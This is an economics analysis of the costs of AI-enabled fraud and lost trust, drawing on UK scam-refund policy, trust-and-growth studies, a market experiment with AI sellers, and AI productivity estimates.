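A guarantee protects buyers who can't tell honest sellers from dishonest ones. With fraud at 3%, a buyer in the invented marketplace loses an average of $3 per purchase, which can justify an 80-cent check. If the marketplace refunds every victim in full, a defrauded buyer loses only the $12 of surplus that an honest purchase would have provided. That averages 36 cents per purchase, so the check is no longer worth making. The refund is a transfer, but society gains from the time buyers save and the purchases they are no longer afraid to make. Society also loses something if the buyers' checks were stopping fraud, so a guarantee works best when the marketplace can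 prevent fraud more cheaply than its customers can.

Offering a guarantee can also signal that a firm has little fraud, because the guarantee costs such a firm much less than it costs a firm with a lot. The British bank TSB promised refunds before the law required them, and Frontier Economics reports that TSB returned an estimated 80% of customers' scam losses. Other firms outside the industry's voluntary refund code returned 17% in 2023.

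How much trust a refund wins back is less clear. *Financial Scams and Consumer Trust* (2025), a PYMNTS Intelligence report commissioned by the payments company Block, surveyed 15,110 American consumers in September 2025. Among victims who had recovered nothing, 70% trusted their bank, compared with 90% of those who had recovered most or all of their money. An analyst can't attribute this 20-point gap to refunds without knowing how much the victims trusted their banks beforehand, because people who already trust their bank may be quicker to report a scam and therefore more likely to recover the money. Banks may also refund some kinds of fraud more readily than others.

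### Readers who trust less and read more

An experiment with readers of a German newspaper, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, provides evidence that fear of fakes can benefit a reliable supplier. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) had 17,199 readers take one of two randomly assigned picture quizzes in February and March 2025. In one quiz, readers had to spot the AI-generated image in each of three pairs, and they got 28% of the answers right. The control group had to say where photographs came from and got 88% right.

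The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation and slightly less trusting of news sources, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Yet over the next three days they visited its website 2.5% more often than the control group did. That difference faded within weeks, but after five months, about 3% of subscribers who had taken the AI quiz had cancelled, compared with about 4% of the control group.

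Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which fakes make every source less reliable, but a newspaper that can check its material loses less reliability than its competitors. Readers therefore have more reason to choose it, even though they trust it less than before. An analyst who relied on trust surveys would have predicted that it would lose readers.

The researchers estimate that the lower cancellation rate is worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. The gain to society is probably smaller, since some of those readers would otherwise have paid for another news source. About 94% of the participants already subscribed, so the experiment mainly shows that people stay with a supplier they know. It doesn't show that an honest but unknown newspaper would gain readers. In the model, sources that can't protect their reliability lose out.

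### When the seller knows more than the buyer

Buyers can't always judge quality even after a purchase. A patient or car owner, for example, may never find out whether the treatment or repair was necessary. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested which rules help in such markets, with both human and AI sellers.

Each market had four sellers and four buyers. A buyer's problem was equally likely to be big or small, and only the seller could tell which. Solving it was worth 10 points to the buyer. An expensive treatment, which cost the seller 6 points, solved either problem. A cheap one, which cost 2 points, solved only small problems. Sellers could therefore cheat by giving the cheap treatment to someone with a big problem, or by charging for the expensive treatment and providing the cheap one. A buyer who stayed out of the market kept 1.6 points.

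| Rule | Buyers who approached a human seller | Buyers who approached an AI seller |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 66% | 44% to 50% |
| Seller must solve the problem | 78% | 77% to 78% |

Liability, the rule that sellers must solve the buyer's problem, removed the disadvantage AI sellers had faced. A weaker rule, letting buyers verify which treatment they received, made almost no difference with human sellers. Buyers still couldn't tell whether the treatment was the right one. When AI played both buyer and seller, every buyer approached a seller under liability, and none did under the weaker rule or without any rule.

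More trade did not always leave buyers better off. Under liability, each group of four buyers earned about 10 points with human sellers, who earned about 5. AI sellers that had no data from earlier games charged high prices, so the buyers earned less than 8 points and the sellers more than 12. AI sellers with data from AI-only markets charged less, and buyers received most of the gain.

The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones, and it was instructed to maximise the seller's earnings. Everyone played a single round, so sellers had no reputation to protect. Liability was automatic and free, whereas a real liability rule requires someone to investigate claims and settle disputes.

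### When banks have to pay

Britain has applied such a rule to scams that trick the victim into making a bank transfer. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most of these victims, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Firms may deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were not careful enough, unless those customers are vulnerable. The rule does not cover card payments, international transfers or cryptocurrency, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

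The payments regulator commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate the rule by comparing its first year with April to December 2023. Scam losses were about 21% lower, and payment firms refunded 65% of them, up from 54%. Firms paid the same total in refunds, so customers received the whole benefit of the fall in losses.

| Annual effect of the policy | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses | £73 million |
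| Extra costs for payment firms, excluding refunds | £44 million to £56 million |
| Net benefit | £17 million to £29 million |
| Likely fall in scams that victims have yet to report | £18 million |
| Growth in international scams, if the policy caused all of it | −£39 million |
| Net benefit after both adjustments | −£4 million to £8 million |

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The best evidence that it worked is that losses fell most at the firms to which it gave the strongest new incentive. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Some of this difference might have appeared without the rule, because firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next.

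UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, disputes the overall picture, reporting that scam losses rose by 19% in 2025. It counts losses when a firm closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts them when the scam takes place and includes only those reported within six months. Both figures can be right, since many claims closed in 2025 were for older scams. But victims take up to 18 months on average to report investment scams, so the rule's effect on these is still unknown.

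The £73 million is also mostly a transfer, so an analyst who counts only destroyed value has to justify the rule by the other harm it prevents. Frontier Economics estimates that there were 34,800 fewer scams a year, which means the rule cost firms about £1,300 to £1,600 per scam avoided. The rule is justified on this basis if a typical scam causes at least that much harm through distress, lost time and lost trade. That seems plausible, as 85% of victims in one survey reported long-term effects, but the evaluation doesn't put a value on those effects.

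The main estimate of the net benefit also leaves out the cost of delays to legitimate payments, which the regulator had forecast at £6 million to £25 million a year. Including that forecast would change the estimate to between −£8 million and £23 million.

### Do refunds make customers careless?

One objection to the rule is that customers who expect a refund will take less care. The Payment Systems Regulator (2024) acknowledged this risk when it proposed lowering the planned limit from £415,000 to £85,000. So far, there is little sign of it. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms rejected 3% of claims over the first 18 months because the customer had been careless, and that the share fell to 2% in early 2026.

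Low rejection rates are weak evidence that customers have not become more careless, however, because firms told Frontier Economics that carelessness was hard to establish even when they suspected it. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims for carelessness, while others rejected none. A stronger reason to doubt that customers have changed their behaviour is that only 24% knew about the policy in January 2025. Because awareness was so low, the data also can't show how people will behave once most of them know they are protected.

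Society can gain when a guarantee leads customers to take less care, because one purpose of a guarantee is to save them time. If a customer skips a check that would take £2 of their time and prevent an average of 50p in harm, society gains £1.50. If the check would have prevented an average of £10 in harm, society loses £8. The deduction of up to £100 gives customers a reason to keep making the more valuable checks.

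Making only banks pay may also leave cheaper defences unused. About 69% of these scams start on online platforms, accounting for 30% of the money lost. Some of these platforms earn advertising revenue from fraudsters. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to take more responsibility. In the United States, victims get much less help from their banks. A Senate investigation that Satyam and colleagues cite found that the three largest banks behind the payment network Zelle reimbursed victims of similar scams only 12% of the time in 2023.

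### Whether AI breaks the pattern of payment fraud

*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* found that, before generative AI, payment fraud grew slightly more slowly than payments because the payment system had become a little more efficient. Scam losses on British bank transfers have since fallen more sharply relative to the amount sent, from £181 to £116 per £1 million, while generative AI improved rapidly.

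This pattern is not guaranteed. The fraud rate on American debit cards more than doubled between 2011 and 2023, a period mostly before ChatGPT. Better payment security can also push criminals to target customers instead. A bank may easily spot a stolen card number, but when a cloned voice persuades a customer to pay, the real customer makes the payment on their usual device.

The British figures don't settle whether AI will break the pattern. They end in September 2025, a year before the National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Some fraud may also have moved to payments that the refund rule doesn't cover. Losses to international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same period, though cryptocurrency scams were already growing before the rule.

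A better test would add defence costs to losses and cover all payment methods. Suppose losses fall from 20p to 15p per £100 of payments while defence costs rise from 10p to 20p. Losses fall by a quarter, but the total cost rises from 30p to 35p. Some defences may be cheaper than others, and *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* recommends spending less on protection such as antivirus software and more on catching criminals.

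### Who loses when large firms win trust

Defences often have fixed costs, which large firms can spread over more customers. For most British payment firms with available data, the annual cost of refunds fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but for one it rose by 2.6%. Smaller and growing firms told Frontier Economics that the costs were harder for them to absorb. The evaluation found no clear evidence that firms had left the market or that fewer had entered, though one year is a short time to see either.

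Trusted firms can also raise their prices. In an extension of their model, Campante and colleagues find that reliable news sources charge more and still sell more, while less reliable ones have to cut their prices. Suppose the best-known sellers in the invented marketplace make half of its 9.75 million sales and raise their prices by $2. The almost $10 million more that buyers pay is a transfer to those sellers. If the increase also prevents 1% of those sales, each of which would have produced a surplus of $20, about $1 million of surplus is lost.

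That $1 million would offset more than a quarter of the $3.45 million that the new defence saved in indirect and defence costs. It excludes the loss from honest newcomers who never open a shop because they can't afford to prove they are genuine. A marketplace could reduce this loss by verifying new sellers cheaply, or by guaranteeing their first sales until they have a record of their own.

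## Whether research on trust and growth can give an economy-wide figure

Estimating the cost of lost trust market by market is slow, and it leaves out every market that nobody has studied. A shortcut starts from the whole economy instead. Economists have found that countries where more people trust each other tend to grow faster, so an analyst could multiply a fall in trust by the effect that one of their studies reports:

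loss of annual growth = fall in trust × growth lost per percentage point of trust

In a passage quoted in *neuroeconomics of trust* (Hamalainen, 2009), the economist Paul Zak estimates that average American incomes would increase by about $400 a year if trust rose from 36% to 51%. To apply this method to AI, an analyst needs to know how far AI has reduced trust and how much each percentage point of trust adds to growth.

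### Has trust fallen since 2022?

Growth studies measure generalised trust with a survey question that asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one has to be very careful in dealing with others. A country's score is the share of people who choose the first answer. The scores have some connection with behaviour. When researchers left wallets in places around Europe and the United States, people returned more of them intact where scores were higher.

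Americans' trust in one another was falling long before generative AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in One Another*, the share of adults who trust most people fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018 in the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey. Pew's own poll also found 34% in 2023–24. Its main survey for that period questioned 36,908 people between July 2023 and March 2024, according to Pew's *Methodology*. The matching 34% figures suggest that trust did not fall suddenly in the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, although they come from different surveys.

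Later evidence is mixed. A Marquette University Law School poll found that 51% of Americans trusted others in November 2025, down four points from 2021, according to the Badger Institute, a Wisconsin think tank. If each poll questioned about 1,000 people, a four-point difference could be due to chance. An unofficial analysis of the General Social Survey, Well-Being in America's *The Long Retreat of Trust*, puts the share at 24.8% in 2024, but describes a slow decline since 1972 with no single break. The two sources report such different levels that comparing a figure from one with an earlier figure from the other could easily suggest a fall that never happened.

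Any estimate of AI's effect also has to exclude the long-term decline in trust. In the Well-Being in America series, trust fell by about 0.4 points a year between 1972 and 2024. At that rate, it would fall by 1.7 points in four years even without AI. An analyst who found a fall of two points between 2022 and 2026 would have only 0.3 points left to explain, and AI would be only one possible cause. Pew Research Center lists losing a job and experiencing discrimination among the events that can make people less trusting.

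### What the growth studies found

Knack and Keefer (1997), in *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?*, compared 29 market economies. The coefficient on trust was 0.082, according to a review by Roth (2024), *Trust and Growth*. Among countries with similar incomes, schooling and investment-goods prices, one with 10 points more trust therefore grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster between 1980 and 1992.

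Zak and Knack (2001), in an article also called *Trust and Growth*, extended the comparison to 41 countries, with trust ranging from 5.5% in Peru to 61.2% in Norway. They obtained a coefficient of 0.063 for growth between 1970 and 1992. To explain the link, they modeled people who invest their savings through brokers who might cheat them. Savers can investigate their brokers, but doing so takes time away from work. In this model, distrust therefore reduces output, and it also discourages saving. When Zak and Knack held investment constant, the coefficient fell only to 0.045, so most of the link between trust and growth did not depend on measured investment.

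Growth might also cause trust, since people may trust each other more easily when they are doing well. Half of the trust figures in the 41-country study came from surveys midway through the growth period, and the rest came from later ones. Zak and Knack tried to correct for growth's effect on trust by using only the differences in trust predicted by each country's shares of Catholics, Muslims and Orthodox Christians. The coefficient barely changed, at 0.060. The correction works only if religion affects growth solely through trust, which is hard to establish.

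Algan and Cahuc (2010), in *Inherited Trust and Growth*, found a more ingenious way round the problem. Parents pass some of their trust on to their children, so the trust of Italian Americans should partly reflect attitudes in Italy when their families left. Italy's later growth can't have affected what those emigrants took with them. Algan and Cahuc used the General Social Survey to compare Americans with ancestors from 24 places, adjusting for age, education, income and religion. They grouped families by when they had probably emigrated to estimate the trust inherited from each place for 1935 and for 2000, leaving at least 25 years between emigration and the income they wanted to explain. They then tested whether incomes had grown more, relative to Sweden's, in places where inherited trust had risen more.

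Each additional point of inherited trust went with about $280 more income per person, at 1990 prices. Algan and Cahuc estimate that France's income in 2000 would have been 11% higher if the French had inherited as much trust as the Swedes. The figure is 6% for the United Kingdom and 69% for Russia. For Africa it is an implausible 546%, which is so high because the model adds the same number of dollars for each point of trust in poor places as in rich ones.

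The weakest part of the method is the estimate for 1935. In a comment on *Inherited Trust and Growth*, Müller, Uslaner and Torgler (2012) accept that the study shows a strong link with growth but note that most of its 1935 figures come from tiny samples. The study's minimum was just over 15 people per place of origin. With 16 people, the margin of error on a share near one half is about plus or minus 25 percentage points. When Algan and Cahuc looked at a longer period, comparing 1910 with 2000, and allowed for past income and political institutions, the effect fell by more than two-thirds and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

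### A two-point fall in trust

Suppose AI permanently reduces generalised trust by two percentage points in an economy of $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of America's. The coefficient of 0.063 has a standard error of 0.020, which gives a 95% range of about 0.024 to 0.102. The table ignores other growth, so all losses are relative to an economy of today's size.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
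| Growth lost per point of trust | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.102 |
| Annual growth lost, in percentage points | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Income lost in the first year | $14 billion | $38 billion | $61 billion |
| Income lost in the tenth year | $140 billion | $380 billion | $610 billion |

The first-year loss is several times the $3 billion to $8 billion that American victims may have lost to AI-related fraud in 2025. By the tenth year, the central estimate is more than five times Gallup's figure for all scam losses. The loss grows because the calculation assumes that lower trust slows growth every year rather than reducing income once.

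The range covers only the statistical error in one coefficient. A bigger problem is that the coefficient is an average for rich and poor countries together. When Zak and Knack let the effect depend on a country's income, they found:

growth gained per point of trust = 0.117 − 0.010 × income per person in 1970, in thousands of dollars

The effect is nearly 0.1 for a country with an income of $2,000 per person and falls to zero at about $12,000. The United States was already at least that rich in 1970 at the prices the study used, so this version of the model implies no American loss.

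The estimates also depend on how much trust a country starts with. Roth followed 75 countries between 1980 and 2019 and tested whether each grew faster after its own trust had risen. A straight-line relationship was weak and statistically insignificant. A curve fitted better, with growth highest when 44.4% of people trusted others. Above that level, more trust went with slower growth, perhaps because tightly knit interest groups resist reform or people become complacent. A simpler method put the peak at 33.3%.

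The next table applies several of these results to the same two-point fall, using the American trust levels that Pew and Marquette found.

| Estimate | Trust before the fall | Change in annual growth, in percentage points | First-year effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knack and Keefer | Any | −0.16 | Loss of $49 billion |
| Zak and Knack, all countries | Any | −0.13 | Loss of $38 billion |
| Roth, main method | 34% | −0.06 | Loss of $18 billion |
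| Roth, simpler method | 34% | About zero | Under $1 billion |
| Roth, main method | 51% | +0.03 | Gain of $9 billion |

Choosing a different poll is enough to turn the loss into a gain. The curve also lost statistical significance when Roth allowed for countries' openness to trade, and when the sample included oil producers and countries without political and economic freedom. The older straight-line results are fragile too. Roth reports that when Berggren and colleagues tested the link in 63 countries in the 1990s and removed outliers, notably China, it was significant in only 10% of their 1,140 regressions.

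### From national averages to phone calls

The early studies compared countries such as Norway and Peru, which differ in far more than trust. Zak and Knack found more trust where courts enforced contracts reliably, officials were less corrupt and incomes were more equal. Some of the growth they attribute to trust may therefore come from good government. If AI made Americans two points less trusting, their courts would still enforce contracts as well as before, so the economy might suffer much less than the comparison between countries implies.

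Those studies also observed hardly any changes in trust. Zak and Knack justified using late surveys by noting that countries' scores in 1981 and 1990–91 correlated at 0.91. But if trust is that stable, a new technology is unlikely to change it much within a few years, and past data contain few examples of what happens when it does change. Roth disputes that trust is stable, noting that it fell from 49.6% to 9.9% in Greece between 1985 and 2015 and rose from 51.7% to 73.9% in Denmark between 1980 and 2015. The Greek case is hard to interpret, however, because Greece went through a severe debt crisis in those years, which probably damaged both trust and growth.

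A more basic difficulty is that the survey question is about people in general, while generative AI mostly threatens trust in particular things, such as a phone call, a photograph or an unknown shop. According to Pew Research Center (2025), 82% of Americans who trust most people would bring in the mail or water plants for a neighbour, compared with 67% of those who don't. But someone willing to do these favours can still refuse to give a caller their card number.

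The shortcut could therefore miss most of the damage. Buyers in the invented marketplace could stay away or spend two more minutes checking each seller while trusting people in general as much as before. The estimated loss would then be zero, even though indirect losses and defence costs came to $13.1 million. After the Madoff fraud, too, investors only had to lose trust in advisers, not in people generally, to withdraw their money. The method could also overstate the damage. If political quarrels made people more suspicious of each other, an analyst might blame AI for a fall in trust that had no effect on how anyone shopped or banked.

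### The right amount of trust

Multiplying a fall in trust by a positive coefficient assumes that every loss of trust is harmful. Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2009), in *The Right Amount of Trust*, tested this assumption for individuals with data on about 102,000 people in the European Social Survey, who rated how far most people can be trusted on a scale from 0 to 10. Household income was highest among those who answered around 7, after allowing for education, age, country and other differences. People at the bottom of the scale had incomes 14% below that peak, about the same gap as between people with and without a college degree. Those who answered 10 had incomes 7.3% below the peak.

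The explanation is that people who trust too little miss good opportunities, while people who trust too much risk too much and get cheated. In Butler and colleagues' model, people earn the most when they correctly judge how many others are honest. Even if higher income makes people more trusting, that would not explain why income falls again at the top of the scale. The researchers also found that trusting people were more likely to have been cheated by banks, food sellers, repairers and sellers of second-hand goods, after allowing for the loss of trust that being cheated causes.

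In the invented marketplace, a loss of trust can be a useful correction. When fraud rises from 1% to 3%, a buyer who values a $100 item at $102 goes from an average gain of 98 cents to an average loss of $1.06, and would be better off trusting less and not buying. A buyer who values it at $112 should still buy, and loses out if fear stops the purchase. Even the first buyer's saving is mostly money that would have gone to a fraudster, so it is not a gain to society as a whole. Whenever the seller was honest, society also loses the $8 the seller would have made.

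Before AI, more people probably trusted too little than too much. In a country where the average answer to the trust question is 5, Butler and colleagues estimate that income is highest at 6.7. A general fall in trust would move many people further from the level that serves them best, though it would protect the most credulous. But if AI makes deception more common, the best level also falls, and nobody has measured by how much. A trust survey alone can't show whether people who trust less have become realistic or too afraid.

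### What a growth coefficient can support

The studies make it plausible that a large, lasting loss of trust would slow growth, particularly in poorer countries. They can't support a dollar figure for generative AI in the United States, because nobody has measured how much AI has reduced generalised trust, and the estimated effect of a two-point fall in trust ranges from a loss of tens of billions of dollars a year to a small gain.

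An analyst who uses the method anyway, as a rough scenario, should state the assumed fall in trust, the starting level and the study that supplied the coefficient. Adding the result to estimates for particular markets would count the same losses twice, because distrust is supposed to slow growth through the checking and missed trade that those estimates already include. National income also leaves out some costs, such as the free time Americans spend dealing with scam messages, which might be worth $4 billion to $8 billion a year.

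Surveys about the kinds of trust that AI threatens would give better evidence. Researchers could ask people each year whether they would act on a call from their bank or buy from an unfamiliar shop, then compare the answers with the same people's actual purchases and payments. Those answers would probably change sooner than generalised trust.

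## Comparing the costs with AI's productivity gains

A market that loses trade to AI-enabled fraud can still be better off with AI if AI saves enough work. Comparing the two requires knowing how much AI has raised productivity, which is the amount people produce per hour of work. Published figures for AI's economic benefits are easy to misuse because some measure past gains, some are forecasts, and some describe the boom in data-centre spending, which is not a productivity gain.

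### The investment boom

American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached roughly $840 billion a year, or about 2.5% of GDP. This spending affects GDP immediately, but it is a cost of AI and will be worthwhile only if the data centres produce something worth more than they cost.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve staff's forecasting model to estimate how much the AI boom had raised American GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which do not add to American GDP, so this spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices also made people feel richer and spend more, and the two effects together raised GDP by about 0.6%.

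Both figures measure extra demand, not higher productivity. In the model, they would largely reverse if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, lowering growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. The simulation leaves out productivity altogether. Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks a small productivity gain from AI is starting to appear, but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large".

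### What the productivity statistics can show

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau raised this figure to 2.4% on 8 December in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so the recent pace is close to normal.

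If growth had stayed at 1.5%, output per hour would now be about 5% lower. AI can explain only part of that difference. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) dates the faster growth to mid-2022, when investment in AI was still small compared with the economy, and concludes that AI is therefore unlikely to be the only initial cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge AI's effect on overall productivity to be small so far, partly because most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still expect large and lasting effects later.

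Furman told a Chinese business newspaper that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019 (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). That would be about a tenth of the 5%. Furman said that some firms have become less productive for now because they employ people to work out how to use AI, most have not yet used it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have made substantial gains.

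The economist Ilian Mihov disagreed in the same article. By Mihov's calculations, the growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from using labour and equipment more efficiently, and efficiency fell in 2026 as productivity growth slowed. Mihov spoke in July, before the strong third quarter, but one quarter is not enough to settle the disagreement.

The official statistics are too imprecise to confirm or rule out a gain of 0.5%. The December revision alone changed one year's growth by 0.3 percentage points, more than half of what Furman thinks AI has added over several years. The national accounts also have no separate line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, so economists must estimate its effect indirectly.

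### Gains that workers and firms report

Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the whole economy, but it did find a productivity gain of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

In programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines studies from 2022 to 2025 and reports an average gain of about a third of a standard deviation. If output follows a bell curve, a typical programmer with AI does better than about 63% of programmers without it. The estimate settled at this level as more studies came out, even though the models were improving. It is weak evidence about coding agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, because most of the studies came too early to test them.

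*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a survey in which workers who had used generative AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%. About half saved almost nothing, some saved more than 20%, and a few took longer than before. Averaged over all workers, including those who did not use AI, the saving was 1.4%. Output rises by that much only if people spend the saved time on equally useful work. Going home early benefits them but does not raise GDP.

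Managers may also overestimate the gains. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at typical American firms and found that measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived. The gains came mostly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs.

### Forecasts

Forecasts of AI's productivity gains differ much more than measurements of them. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from AI, given the tasks that models of the time were meant to perform. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, contrasts this with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's view that massive gains are possible. Acemoglu's forecast is now mainly of historical interest, since current models can do far more.

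*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) is a good example of a high forecast. In experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, each year of progress in AI models cut the time needed for a task by 8%. The forecast extends this trend for ten years and multiplies three numbers:

19.9% of tasks × 175.1% average gain × 57% labour share of costs ≈ 20%

The economy would be about a fifth more productive after ten years. The 175% is an extrapolation, and the calculation assumes firms will adopt AI for every task in the 19.9%. The forecast could also be too low, because AI may learn to do other tasks.

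Furman's own forecast, which lies between these views, is that productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. That would add roughly $330 billion to American output in the first year and more in each later year. Any comparison that includes these future gains should use forecasts of fraud costs for the same years, not the costs in 2025 or 2026.

### The multiplier at which lost trust cancels the gain

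Furman's 0.5% gain is worth about $165 billion a year, based on GDP of about $33.0 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026. The GDP figure comes from Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, which republishes official data. The slightly faster growth in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) would raise that GDP figure by only about $50 billion.

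Lost trust cancels this gain if the indirect losses and defence costs that AI causes add up to the same amount. The cost multiplier at which this happens is:

break-even multiplier = productivity gain ÷ AI-attributable direct losses

The working range for direct losses to individual American victims in 2025 is $3 billion to $8 billion. The break-even multiplier is about 55 at the low end of that range and 21 at the high end, so each dollar stolen would have to cause at least $21 of other harm before distrust outweighed the productivity gain.

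The numerator and denominator are both uncertain, so the table also shows the ratio for other values. The 0.1% reflects the view that AI has achieved very little so far. The 0.8% is what the workers' time savings would be worth if the same savings applied across the American economy and all the saved time became output (1.4% of hours multiplied by the 57% labour share). The $16 billion is based on the higher guesses about how much AI involvement victims fail to notice.

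| Productivity gain | Direct losses of $3 billion | Direct losses of $8 billion | Direct losses of $16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of GDP ($33 billion) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5% of GDP ($165 billion) | 55 | 21 | 10 |
| 0.8% of GDP ($264 billion) | 88 | 33 | 17 |

Some of the omissions make the test too favourable to AI. The figure for direct losses excludes businesses and is a year older than the GDP figure, and AI-enabled fraud has probably grown since. The $165 billion also excludes the cost of the data centres. The buildings and chips will last for several years, so part of their $840 billion cost should be subtracted from the gain in each year that firms use them.

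The test is also too harsh on AI because it can count the same cost twice. When an accounts clerk spends an hour checking invoices for AI forgeries, output per hour falls. A productivity gain inferred from national statistics already reflects that loss, so subtracting the clerk's hour would count it again. Gains from experiments or workers' reports of time saved on particular tasks do not have this problem, because they leave the checks out.

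### What multipliers the evidence supports

The studies of earlier kinds of fraud imply multipliers well below 21, apart from spam.

| Evidence | Costs per dollar of direct loss | What the costs include |
|---|---|---|
| All fraud in England and Wales, 2023–24 | 0.8 | Precautions and official response |
| Withdrawals after the Madoff fraud | About 0.9 | Four years of lost benefit, guessed at 1 cent per dollar a year |
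| Consumers in six European countries, 2015 | 1.2 to 4.3 | Money and time spent on protection |
| Online card fraud in Britain, 2010 | 5 to 6 | Lost trade and defence |
| Spam | 100 or more | Filters, servers, wasted time and missed messages |

The first and third rows leave out forgone transactions, so their true multipliers are higher. The European range is based on mean losses. Card fraud is the most complete case, although its multiplier depends on assumptions about where frightened shoppers went instead. With a multiplier of 6, AI-enabled fraud would cause $18 billion to $48 billion in indirect losses and defence costs, or 11% to 29% of the $165 billion gain. Lost trust would then be a serious cost but would not cancel the benefit.

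Using the ratio for spam would reverse that conclusion, but its denominator is what spammers and their advertisers earned, whereas the denominator of the fraud multiplier is what victims lose.

Spammers could also afford to waste far more of other people's time for each dollar they earned. Because a fraudster's average takings have to cover the cost of each attempt, there is a limit to how much time targets can lose for each dollar stolen:

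value of targets' time ≤ cost of one attempt to the target ÷ cost of one attempt to the fraudster

Suppose each attempt takes 30 seconds of the target's time, worth 20 cents at $24 an hour. If the attempt costs the fraudster $1.05, including accounts and a way to move the money, targets lose at most 19 cents of time for each dollar stolen. If it costs 5 cents, they can lose up to $4. Wasted time alone could produce a multiplier of 21 only if a complete attempt cost the fraudster less than 1 cent. Sending a spam email cost far less than that, so its multiplier could be much higher.

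Model fees in Squire's experiment were 1.5 cents per conversation, already close to that level. The price of accounts, phone numbers and ways to receive money may therefore limit the multiplier more than the price of AI does. If criminals learned to get these almost for free, fraud would come to resemble spam, and its multiplier might approach spam's. Platforms and banks that make accounts expensive for criminals therefore also protect people who never receive a fraudulent payment request.

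This limit applies only to the time that targets spend on fraudulent messages, and not to forgone transactions, because one famous fraud can scare millions of people away from legitimate transactions.

### Where the gains and the costs fall

The economy-wide test combines the gains to people who benefit from AI with the losses to people harmed by the distrust it causes. These are often different people in different markets. The table compares four markets in dollars per $100 of trade or pay. The costs include indirect losses and defence but exclude stolen money.

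| Market | Gain from AI | Cost of lost trust | What rests on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance coding, per $100 of jobs | $4.26 | $3.06 | Part of the cost |
| Payments and remote banking, per $100 paid | 3 cents | 2.4 cents | Very little |
| Second-hand marketplaces and small shops, per $100 of sales | $1.20 | $1.31, or 97 cents with a better defence | Neither; the cost is in line with one study |
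| Work inside firms, per $100 of pay | $1.40 | 42 cents | The gain |

The rows cannot be added together, because the same $100 may pay for a coding job, pass through a bank and end up as somebody's wages.

#### Freelance hiring

Freelance hiring has the best evidence on costs. The 1% fall in surplus from losing written proposals comes to about $1.30 per job, and reading the extra applications adds roughly $2, for a total of about $3.30 on a $108 job.

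The size of the productivity gain is an assumption. The average worker's cost of doing a job was about $46 before ChatGPT, so if AI cuts it by 10%, it saves $4.60. A saving of about 7% would just cover the costs of lost trust. Given the results in programming, a larger saving seems likely, but none of the studies measured it on the same jobs. The 1% already includes the time that applicants save on writing proposals, so that time shouldn't be counted again in the gain.

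#### Payments and remote banking

Good data exist on direct losses from payment fraud, but not on how much AI saves banks and customers or how much more cautious it has made them.

Suppose an AI assistant saves a bank and its customer a combined $6 a year in staff time and waiting, on an account that handles $20,000 of payments. Because of AI, the customer also spends ten more minutes a year checking whether calls and messages really come from the bank, which costs $4. One customer in 100 goes back to using a branch, which costs $70 a year in the old British calculation, or an average of 70 cents per customer. The added costs total $4.70 per customer, which is less than the $6 gain.

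The answer changes if customers spend more than 13 minutes a year on these checks, and ten minutes may be too low an estimate. Someone might lose three hours a year to daily scam attempts, and a tenth of that would be 18 minutes, though many of those scams have nothing to do with banks. Banks could shorten the checks by letting customers confirm a call in the bank's app.

A return to branches would be more expensive, though there is no sign of one. If 8% of customers gave up remote banking, the $5.60 average cost would use up nearly the whole saving, even if nobody else did any checking.

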